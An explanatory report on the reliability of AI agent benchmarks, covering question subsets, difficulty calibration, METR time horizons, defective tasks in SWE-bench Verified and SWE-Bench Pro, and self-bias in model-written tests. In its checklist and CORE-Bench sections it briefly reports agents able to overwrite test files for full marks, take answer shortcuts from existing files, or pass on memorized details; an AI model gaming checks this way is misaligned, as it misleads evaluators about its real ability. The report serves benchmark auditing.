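Knowing each question's difficulty helped, but a few questions still could not replace hundreds. Fifty questions spread across difficulty levels were about as accurate as 85 chosen at random. Ten questions were close to useless for either purpose. With 50, a release that made the agent three points worse could easily go unnoticed, and She and Lin acknowledge that they did not measure how often a subset would miss such a decline.

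*Adaptive testing* chooses each question based on the agent's earlier results, always taking the one that gives the most information at the current estimate of ability. With 50 questions, the Rasch version missed the full score by 6.46 points, worse than random selection. The most informative questions are not representative, so the score depends heavily on the statistical model's predictions for the rest. A version that models several abilities had much smaller errors, 1.97 points with 100 questions and 1.03 with 200. She and Lin still deployed the fixed subsets, which are simpler to run and let developers compare the same questions across releases.

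Research on ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks also shows that a subset of questions can rank models well overall and still put many pairs in the wrong order. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measured the smallest score gap at which a subset ranks two models correctly at least 80% of the time. On MMLU, that gap was 12.5 points for ten questions chosen by the tinyBenchmarks method and 20 points for ten random questions. With 500 questions, it was two points for both. On most of the benchmarks, random selection was competitive from about 250 questions. With 25 questions from a harder version of MMLU, no method could reliably order models less than five points apart, which included about half of all pairs in a group of 32 models of the same size.

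*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) tested the information formula more directly. It compared two ways of selecting the most informative questions, one of which allowed for uncertainty in the questions' difficulty. Neither was reliably better than random selection at recovering the full set's ranking, whatever the number of questions selected.

### Calibrating on weaker agents

Calibration is least reliable for new agents that are better than the old ones, which are the agents developers most want to know about. If every earlier agent failed a task, their results cannot show whether it is slightly or far too hard for them, because any sufficiently high difficulty fits those results equally well. Tasks that distinguished earlier agents also become uninformative when new agents pass them all. A new agent may also find different tasks hard, in which case the old order of difficulty no longer applies.

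Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, measured the effect with 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, none of which tested agents. In one experiment, they chose the calibration models at random. In the other, they calibrated on the weaker half of the models and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the average error, in points, with 50 questions.

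| Method | Calibrated on similar models | Calibrated on weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Full tinyBenchmarks method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample with a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The method that was most accurate for similar models was off by almost 13 points when applied to better models, and using 200 questions only reduced the error to 11.1 points. The simple average was barely affected because it does not use other models' results. The tinyBenchmarks method lost its advantage, but its accuracy did not collapse.

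The corrected random sample was the only method that still beat the simple average. Suppose the invented agent attempts 20 of its 50 tasks, chosen at random, and passes 15. A regression on older agents' results predicts an average of 72% on those tasks but 64% on the other 30. The sample was apparently a little easy, so the method lowers the estimate:

$$0.75 + \tfrac{30}{50}\,(0.64-0.72) = 0.70.$$

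If the predictions are poor, the correction adds little, but the random sample still protects the estimate from large systematic errors. For better models, however, the gain was only 0.6 points with 50 questions and almost nothing with 200.

A calibration can stay accurate when the system being tested changes. She and Lin applied their 200-question subset to five other families of agents with different scaffolds, tools and models, and the average error rose only from 1.40 to 1.47 points. But Ndzomga found that task selections became less reliable as agents improved, and recommends rerunning the full benchmark after any large increase in ability.

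New results from the system being tested are the best safeguard. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted 27 new models' scores on many benchmarks, using only earlier models' scores and a few of each new model's own. The typical error fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of that fall is automatic, because the known scores are counted as having no error. Even so, adding a few of the new model's scores helped more than adding more old models.

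### The Hard split of SWE-Bench Pro V2

When the best agents pass nearly every task, builders can keep a benchmark useful by focusing on the tasks agents still fail. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) did this after repairing a set of coding tasks and reducing it from 731 to 642. A task qualified for the Hard split if at least two of five model families failed it. Expert review removed three of the 54 candidates.

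On all 642 tasks, 11 systems scored between 87.2% and 99.4%. On the 51 Hard tasks, the same systems scored between 52.9% and 98.0%. Dan and colleagues give Wilson intervals only for the full set, but the same formula gives them for the Hard split:

| Model | All 642 tasks | 95% interval | 51 Hard tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.4% to 99.8% | 98.0% | 89.7% to 99.7% |
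| GPT-6-Astra | 96.9% | 95.2% to 98.0% | 90.2% | 79.0% to 95.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 92.9% to 96.3% | 58.8% | 45.2% to 71.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 91.4% to 94.9% | 88.2% | 76.6% to 94.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 84.4% to 89.6% | 52.9% | 39.5% to 65.9% |

The intervals are several times wider on the Hard split than on the full set, but the gaps between some models grow even more. GPT-6-Astra leads Gemini by two points on the full set and by 31 on the Hard split, where it solves 46 tasks to Gemini's 30. An exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.0025 or less, however their failures overlap. The two models are nearly tied on the other 591 tasks, so those tasks add almost nothing to this comparison, as the information formula predicts.

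The Hard split still cannot separate the top four systems, and Dan and colleagues say that ranking them would require harder tasks. Gemini scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on the full set but almost 30 points lower on the Hard split. Sonnet 5 fails only six of the Hard tasks but about 38 of the others, while Gemini fails 21 Hard tasks and about 12 others. No single order of difficulty fits both patterns, so a single scale of ability cannot fully describe the two systems, and a ranking on the Hard split cannot replace a ranking on the whole benchmark.

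The selection rule also puts a model family at a disadvantage if its failures helped to choose the tasks, because some of those failures were bad luck. The builders edited the instructions of 39 of the 51 tasks after choosing them, and some of these tasks may have been hard only because of the old wording. The Hard scores are best read as results on this particular set of tasks.

### Difficulty measured in human working time

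METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person, which does not depend on earlier agents. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each agent six times on each of more than 100 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes people time $t$, the agent's chance of success is

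$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The agent succeeds half the time when $t = h$, so $h$ is its *50% time horizon*. The curve has the same shape as the IRT model, with $\ln h$ as the ability and $\ln t$ as the difficulty. But the steepness $\beta$ belongs to the agent and not to the task. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$, in the form that METR (2026) uses:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

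With $h = 12$ hours and $\beta = 1$, the 80% horizon is $12 \times \tfrac14 = 3$ hours. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a human, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can work alone for 12 hours.

An agent with this curve passes a ten-minute task 98.6% of the time, so such a task provides only about a twentieth as much information as a 12-hour one. The estimate depends mainly on tasks close to the horizon, and METR has few that long. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than 12 times the lower, which amounts to over a year of progress if horizons double every four months. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally and says the human completion times for long tasks are more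 often guesses.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It had already enlarged the task set in January, but its February 2026 progress report describes even the larger version as nearly saturated. The choice of statistical method matters more when a task set is nearly saturated. When METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

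The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for an AI agent. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* criticises METR for not modelling this variation in difficulty between tasks of equal length, so that its horizons apply only to a task of typical difficulty. The critique estimates that the 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten, but that allowing for the variation would shift forecasts by at most about a year.

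Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks take humans with the difficulty implied by 26 AI systems' results. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the AI systems. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing plots of this relationship alongside the horizons, especially as METR adds longer tasks.

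The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for this uncertainty widened the horizons' intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally moves every horizon by the same factor. The trend is therefore better established than any single horizon. But if the people who did METR's long tasks were faster than those who did its short ones, the trend could also be wrong, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

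METR lists further limits of the horizon measure. Its tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks, and agents do worse on messier tasks. The people it times are new to each project, so they probably take longer than someone who already knows the work.

METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. It also includes work that requires judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The longer tasks address the shortage of tasks at the top of the range, but the times humans need for them are estimates,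 so the uncertainty that ErnestScribbler measured may well be larger for these tasks.

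## Defective tasks that survive expert review

Engineers who re-examined two well-known coding benchmarks found many tasks that could reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones. Human review is supposed to catch such errors. The methods described so far depend on it, because they treat every pass as finished work and every fail as unfinished work.

### What misgrading does to a score

Let $\mu$ be the agent's true success rate, $s$ the chance that the verifier passes correct work, and $f$ the chance that it passes wrong work. The expected score is then

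$$E[\hat p] = \mu s + (1-\mu) f.$$

A perfect verifier has $s = 1$ and $f = 0$, so the expected score equals $\mu$. For any other verifier, anyone who knows $s$ and $f$ can work back from the score to the true rate:

$$\mu = \frac{E[\hat p]-f}{s-f}.$$

Suppose 8 of the invented agent's 50 tasks reject all correct work and the other 42 grade perfectly. Then $s = 42/50 = 0.84$ and $f = 0$, and no agent can score above 84%. The agent's 35 passes all come from the 42 valid tasks, so its success rate on those is 35/42, or 83%. That is 13 points above the reported score and also above the top of the Wilson interval for 35 of 50 (80.9%), because the interval accounts only for chance.

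If the same 8 tasks accept any work, 8 of the 35 passes are no evidence of the agent's ability. The agent then solved 27 of the other 42 tasks, or 64%. Correcting a score therefore requires knowing whether the defective tasks wrongly pass or wrongly fail work, as well as knowing that they make up 16% of the benchmark.

Misgrading does less damage to comparisons. If two agents face the same $s$ and $f$, the expected gap between their scores is

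$$E[\hat p_A - \hat p_B] = (s-f)(\mu_A - \mu_B).$$

If nobody can pass eight of a benchmark's 50 tasks, a real gap of ten points between two agents shrinks to 8.4. The benchmark then works like one with 42 tasks, and if the agents disagree on 30% of those, the smallest detectable gap rises from 21 to 23 points.

### Three reviewers per task on SWE-bench Verified

To build SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had 93 Python developers check 1,699 tasks. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers then separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the problem report was and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that received even one rating of 2 or 3. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became the benchmark. OpenAI thought the filter was probably too strict. With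 the best scaffold, GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose within groups of tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every defect they flagged. The reviewers found serious defects in 82 of the 138 tasks, or 59.4%. In 49 tasks, the tests were what OpenAI calls narrow, requiring implementation details missing from the problem report. In 26, the tests were too wide, checking for features not requested in the report. The other seven had assorted problems.

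One task with narrow tests comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task is to make the program's diagrams show the type of each variable. The developers' fix happened to add a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name still fails, because the tests stop with an import error.

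One of the wide tests comes from the algebra library sympy. The developers had fixed three problems with `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but the task describes only one, a missing root at zero. Models often fixed that problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

Both defects arise because the developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, while the benchmark uses them to grade solutions written without seeing that fix. The 2024 reviewers may have missed the defects because the choices made in a fix look natural to someone who has just read it. Some reviewers also did not know the projects well beforehand, although OpenAI gave them time to study the code.

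The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. The 82 defective tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, almost the same share as in the invented example. This is a minimum, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. The tests for those tasks accept at least one solution, since o3 passed them consistently, but they may also accept wrong ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of a 5% to 10% error rate, or 25 to 50 tasks.

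Defects are bound to gather among the tasks that strong agents fail. If a share $d$ of tasks rejects all work and the agent solves a share $\mu$ of the rest, the share of its failures that come from defects is

$$\frac{d}{d+(1-d)(1-\mu)}.$$

With $d$ at 16%, defects cause 21% of the failures of an agent that solves 30% of the valid tasks. For the invented agent, which solves 83% of them, defects cause 8 of its 15 failures, or 53%. For an agent that solves 95%, the figure is 79%. The share rises because a better agent fails fewer valid tasks, while the number of defective tasks stays the same. Auditors of a strong model's failures should therefore expect to trace about 60% of them to defects, even if the rest of the benchmark is sound. For the same reason, any subset that builders select because strong agents fail it will contain a higher proportion of defective tasks than the full benchmark.

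METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) seems to offer contrary evidence. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed AI-written code for three of the benchmark's projects. They checked 31 solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid solution for only one task. With so few tasks, the Wilson interval for that share runs from 0.7% to 18%. Some of the five models that wrote the solutions were also much weaker than o3, and their failures were more often due to errors in their code. METR counted good solutions that the tests had actually rejected, while OpenAI judged whether the tests would reject good solutions in general. METR's count can therefore miss a defective task, because an agent that fails one may have got it wrong anyway.

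### SWE-Bench Pro under the same scrutiny

After the February audit, OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks that usually require larger changes to the code. OpenAI withdrew this advice five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers judged each task, forming their own opinions before they saw the filter's analysis.

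| | AI agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tasks whose main fault is tests that check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI's overall estimate of about 30% lies between the two counts. The engineers agreed with the agents on the type of defect in 74% of cases, and they found several faults in one task more often than the agents did. Neither count includes defects in the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

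Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models had reached 80.3% on this set, although by the lower count only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so they must have passed at least 56 broken ones. A model can pass a broken task by guessing the unstated detail, by submitting an incomplete fix that weak tests accept, or by having seen the answer before. The 84% ceiling in the invented example is therefore a worst case, in which the defective tasks reject every correct solution.

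### Repairing the tasks

In October 2026, Dan and colleagues released SWE-Bench Pro V2. They call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. In the formula, this means $s = 1$ and $f = 0$.

Two checks flagged possible defects in tasks that had already been through two rounds of repairs. In the first, a language model compared each instruction with the tests and the reference solution without running anything, and a person reviewed its findings. This flagged 161 tasks. In the second, four agents attempted every task, and another model read each failed run to decide whether the agent or the task was at fault. This flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first check had missed. Some defects become visible only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

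Twenty-three engineers then worked through the 200 flagged tasks in 404 hours, or about two hours a task. Each instruction had to state every behaviour the tests checked, without revealing how the reference solution achieved it. The engineers did not loosen tests to fit an instruction, because that would have changed what the task measured. If the tests were faulty, they usually discarded the task.

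One repaired task concerned a security scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. The hidden test required the name `Sample`, but the instruction didn't specify that `.app` should be dropped from `Sample.app`. No agent passed this task until the engineers added that rule, and then all five systems compared passed.

The engineers validated each revised instruction by *blind re-implementation*. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the new text alone. The revision went into the release only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This is a stronger check than a second reading, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't use it to fill gaps in the instruction.

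However, a successful re-implementation proves only that correct work can pass, not that wrong work will fail. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks for inadequate tests; the tests for one of them accepted a data cache whose save function did nothing. They also confirmed that submitting no changes fails every remaining task, but even a very weak test should reject an unchanged submission.

V2 repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89. Together these are 66% of the tasks, about twice OpenAI's estimate of the broken share, but the two figures count different things. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading files. Many of these edits made the verifier run only the relevant tests, because running a project's whole test suite sometimes exhausted the memory, which could make a correct solution pass on one run and fail on another. Another 21 tasks fall under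 "miscellaneous", and 15 of those received new wording that fixed no defect.

Excluding these two groups leaves 236 tasks, or 32%, close to OpenAI's figure. The number of flags isn't a reliable count of defects either, because the engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks.

OpenAI and V2's builders may still disagree about which tasks are broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its findings without the verdict on each task, so outsiders cannot check. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail listing what reviewers checked, what they removed, and which unstated requirements the tests assume, along with a second score on any cleaner subset. For a benchmark of 50 tasks, publishing the verdict on each one would take very little work.

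### Auditing passes as well as failures

An audit that covers only failures will miss incorrect solutions that passed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined solutions by three coding agents that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed for their fix. When the researchers ran each project's full set of tests, 7.8% of the passing solutions failed.

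They then had a language model write new tests to expose differences between each passing solution and the developers' fix, and found differences in 29.6% of cases. A difference is not always an error, so they checked 77 of the differing solutions by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. Altogether, they estimate that about 11% of passing solutions were incorrect, which raised the agents' scores by about six points.

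Suppose the hypothetical agent's results contain both kinds of error. Eight tasks reject all correct work, and 4 of the agent's 35 passes (11%) went to incorrect work. The agent then solved 31 of the 42 tasks that accept correct work.

| Audit | Passes counted | Tasks counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 50 | 70% |
| Failures only | 35 | 42 | 83% |
| Passes only | 31 | 50 | 62% |
| Both | 31 | 42 | 74% |

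Before any audit, the two errors nearly cancel, and the score is four points too low. Auditing only the failures makes it nine points too high, so a partial audit can leave a score less accurate than no audit would, even if every correction is right.

An audit of one model's failures can also favour that model, because it re-examines that model's wrongly rejected solutions while a rival's correct solutions to other tasks stay rejected. Dan and colleagues examined failed runs from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Using two companies' models reduces this problem, but the audit could still miss a defect that causes only other companies' models to fail.

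*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on solutions known to be right or wrong, such as a reference solution with one step removed, which should fail, or with a harmless step added, which should pass. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the verifiers for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a reference solution with one block of changes missing. On Agents' Last Exam, which covers professional work in many fields, the paper confirmed defects in 27 of 82 tasks. Of 158 suspected defects there that an AI reviewer tried and failed to refute, 91 made the verifier too lenient and 29 made it too strict. One verifier for a data-processing task gave full marks even when every transaction belonged to an "unknown customer".

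These results suggest that wrong passes are more common than wrong failures, but the method may undercount strict verifiers. Narrow tests reject correct solutions that differ greatly from the reference, and small changes to the reference rarely produce such solutions. Similarly, *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which describes an automatic audit tool, notes that a verifier can seem reasonably tolerant until an agent submits correct output in a different order and the verifier rejects it.

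Estimates of how many passing solutions are wrong also depend on what counts as wrong. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. That figure is adjusted for their having accepted only 68% of the human fixes that their projects had actually adopted. Many of the rejections were for poor code quality, which the benchmark doesn't claim to test. Half is therefore too high an estimate of the share of passing solutions that are incorrect, but it does show that code that passes is often not ready for use.

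*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of both failed and passed runs on CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45 tasks in which agents rerun the code behind published research. A language model searched the failed runs for agents that had done the work properly, and the passed runs for wrong procedures or calculations. It also searched all runs for answers that the agent could have read from existing files. People then checked every failed run and every run the model had flagged. The audit found 15 errors in tasks and 20 tasks with shortcuts. Earlier audits would have struggled to find them, because weaker agents didn't get far enough to run into the errors or exploit the shortcuts.

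Other defects appear only after reviewers have checked the tasks. According to *Benchmarks as Software*, 12 of the 28 tasks that needed repair in Terminal-Bench 2.0 broke after release, when software packages or websites they relied on changed. Rerunning the reference solutions from time to time catches most of these faults with little effort.

### A checklist for builders

Zhu and colleagues drew on earlier failures to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is built around their two requirements. Outcome validity concerns the verdict, and corresponds to $s = 1$ and $f = 0$. Task validity concerns the task itself, and even a perfect verifier can't guarantee it. An agent that lacks the skill may still reach the right end state by a shortcut, and a broken environment may prevent a skilled agent from succeeding.

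The ten items on task validity include fixed software versions, a clean environment for every run, no access to the answers, and an automatic solver that shows each task can be solved. The items on outcome validity depend on the type of grading. A verifier that searches for text should accept equivalent wording and should not reward an agent for listing every possible answer. A verifier that compares end states should allow every valid result and also check for unwanted changes elsewhere. Another 13 items cover reporting, such as an estimate of how much known flaws affect the scores.

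Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The table also includes CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications that the researchers used as a separate case study.

| Benchmark | Defect | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | Agents could overwrite the test files | 100% possible with no task solved |
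| CVE-Bench | The verifier looked for a command in a log, whether or not it had run | 32.5 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Tests varied the input numbers but not their arrangement | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (website tasks) | The verifier ignored irrelevant extra text, and a model judge accepted empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | Websites had changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

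The checklist is most useful while a benchmark is being built, when builders can fix faults before anyone publishes a score. It is cruder as a measure of quality, because each item counts for one point however serious the fault. It also records whether builders took a precaution, not how well it worked. One item is whether they verified the test cases, for example by human review. Three reviewers checked each task in SWE-bench Verified, and at least 82 defective tasks still passed.

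### Ranking agents with an imperfect set

Many people use benchmarks only to find out which agent is better, and a benchmark with defective tasks can still show that. *Benchmarks as Software* tested 19 agents on Terminal-Bench before and after the repair of 28 tasks. Some scores changed by as much as 12 points, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.958 (95% interval 0.88 to 0.98). Five tasks accounted for almost two thirds of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. The old verifiers had often rejected valid solutions to these five.

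The repairs made little difference to weak agents' scores. Of the 28 tasks, 19 were hard tasks that weak agents rarely solve in any version, and the two weakest agents scored slightly lower after the repairs. A benchmark with defects like these can still show that one agent is much better than another, particularly when both score well below the maximum.

The repair did change the order of agents that were close together in the ranking. Some moved by as many as three places, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over seven points more than the general trend predicted. The formula for gaps assumes that $s$ and $f$ are the same for every agent, and here they evidently weren't. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that weak tests had put 24% of the top 50 entries on SWE-bench Verified's leaderboard in the wrong position.

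Defective tasks matter most when scores are close to the highest achievable score. In the six months before OpenAI's February audit, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. If the 82 defective tasks had rejected every correct solution, no agent could have scored above 83.6%. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently with the help of details memorized in training. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month gain.

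## How model-written material can favour some models

Unequal grading is more likely when a language model helped build the benchmark. To save experts' time, some builders have models write *seed content*, meaning the drafts, example tasks, records, emails or documents that the builders use to make tasks and environments. *Self-bias* is the advantage a model gets when it wrote the test material or judges its own answers.

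### Where a model's writing enters

GPT-5.2 Pro specified the 2,910 tasks in *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which are small tasks on web pages, such as filtering a table or moving a slider, and Claude Code built the pages. For *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-V3 was given snippets of real code and used them to write solutions, tests and finally the programming problems. For the agent benchmark *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026), models invented user requests, carried them out with real online tools, and turned the successful runs into checks for other agents.

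| Material | How it could favour the model that wrote it |
|---|---|
| Seed tasks | They may stay within the kinds of work that the model does well |
| Database records | Names, formats and values may follow patterns that the model expects |
| Emails and documents | The model may find its own wording easier to interpret |
| Simulated user | An agent from the same family may misread the user's requests less often |
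| Reference solution | It may contain a mistake that the model repeats when it is tested |
| Verifier | It may accept only the approach that the model would take, or prefer its style |

Errors in the reference solution and the verifier matter most because they directly affect whether a run passes. In DynamicMCPBench, agents work in a recording of the original run. A tool call unlike any in the recording returns an error, so an agent that finds a new route fails. When annotators reviewed one model's results, they would have passed 230 of the 461 runs that the verifier had failed. An agent that works like the model behind the recording should lose fewer passes this way, but Kamiński and colleagues did not test whether it does.

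### Writing the test and judging the answers

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues at Google (2025) measured the effect of writing a test separately from the effect of judging it. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 both to build the tests and to translate in six directions: from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo into English, and from English into Bemba and Aymara. For each direction, each model wrote 200 texts, all three translated them, and the model that wrote the texts scored the translations. The next table shows the average ranks for the four directions into English, where 1 is best.

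| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model ranked first on its own test. If $r_{i,j}$ is model $i$'s average rank on model $j$'s test, and there are $M$ models, the self-bias of model $i$ is

$$\text{bias}_i = r_{i,i} - \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_{i,j}.$$

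For Claude this is $1.12 - (1.56+1.78)/2 = -0.55$, and a negative value means that the model does better on its own test than on the other models' tests. The measure is relative, so if GPT and Claude favour themselves, Gemini falls in their rankings and looks self-biased even if it isn't.

Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of writing the test by having an independent program score the translations. They isolated the effect of judging by having the models score translations of human-written texts.

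| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judged the translations only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Wrote the texts and judged the translations | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Writing the test had a smaller effect than judging it for all three models. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because doing both had a larger effect than writing alone. But for Gemini and GPT, judging alone had a larger effect than doing both. The comparison is rough because the texts were different, but it doesn't suggest that the effects simply add up.

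The bias from writing the texts seems to come from a lack of variety. In Bemba and Aymara, in which the models are weaker, they reused a few patterns. 22.3% of Gemini's texts repeated at least ten four-word sequences, and Gemini translated its own garbled texts better than its rivals did. When the models wrote in English, self-bias was at most 0.15 in either direction. Gemini also showed no self-bias on texts in Kurdish, in which it may be stronger than in the other three languages.

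More varied texts reduced self-bias, but only partly. From each model's 200 texts, Xu and colleagues selected the 50 most similar to one another and the 50 most varied. With the independent program as judge, self-bias went from −0.24 on the most similar texts to −0.17 on the most varied for Gemini, from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT, and from −0.21 to slightly above zero for Claude. When the models also judged, Claude still had a bias of −0.60 on its most varied texts, and GPT's bias barely changed.

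These figures do not transfer directly to agent benchmarks. Translation quality is a matter of degree, while most agent verifiers check an end state, and most agent tasks are in English. Xu and colleagues also tested open-ended chat, which is not an agent task either. Gemini and Claude had almost no self-bias there in English or Korean, but GPT's was about −0.2 in both. The finding most relevant to agents is that a model can gain an advantage just by writing the test, even when it does not do the grading.

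### Shared mistakes in the answer key

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, studied tests with right and wrong answers, which are closer to what an agent verifier checks. They divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, because some tests are harder than others. Self-bias is the difference between this ratio on the model's own test and on a test written by people:

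$$B = \frac{a_{\text{own}}}{\bar a_{\text{own}}} - \frac{a_{\text{human}}}{\bar a_{\text{human}}},$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy and $\bar a$ is the group's average. Across seven models, the average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the group averages 70% on both tests, a model that also scores 70% on the human-written mathematics test would score about 77% on its own.

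Yuan and colleagues then measured three possible causes. To measure the effect of style, they had each model reword questions that people had written. To measure the effect of the choice of questions, they had each model write its own, which another model, o3-mini, then reworded and answered as a stand-in for a human. To measure the effect of wrong answers in the key, they had each model answer human-written questions and used its answers as the key.

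| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Style of the questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong answers in the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Total self-bias, measured directly | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The three effects add up to more than the measured total, so their exact shares are uncertain, but errors in the answer key clearly matter most. A model that gets a question wrong when writing the key tends to make the same mistake when taking the test. It then gets credit for a wrong answer, while a model that answers correctly loses the point.

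In an agent benchmark, the reference solution and the verifier serve as the answer key. Suppose the invented agent's underlying model wrote the 50 reference solutions, and four are wrong in a way that the agent repeats. The agent is wrongly passed on those four tasks, and a rival that does them correctly is wrongly failed. The gap shifts by eight tasks, or 16 percentage points, in the invented agent's favour.

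### Direct tests on agent and coding tasks

A few studies have looked for self-bias on agent and coding tasks, and on average they find little. Kamiński and colleagues tested 24 models on 750 tasks written by models from several families. For the 17 models whose families had written some of the tasks, the success rate was on average 0.5 points higher on their own family's tasks than on the rest. (A task counted as solved only if the agent passed it three times out of three.) The average conceals large differences:

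| Model | Gap in points | Other families' tasks | Own family's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | +28.2 | 24.0% | 52.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | +25.5 | 46.4% | 71.9% |
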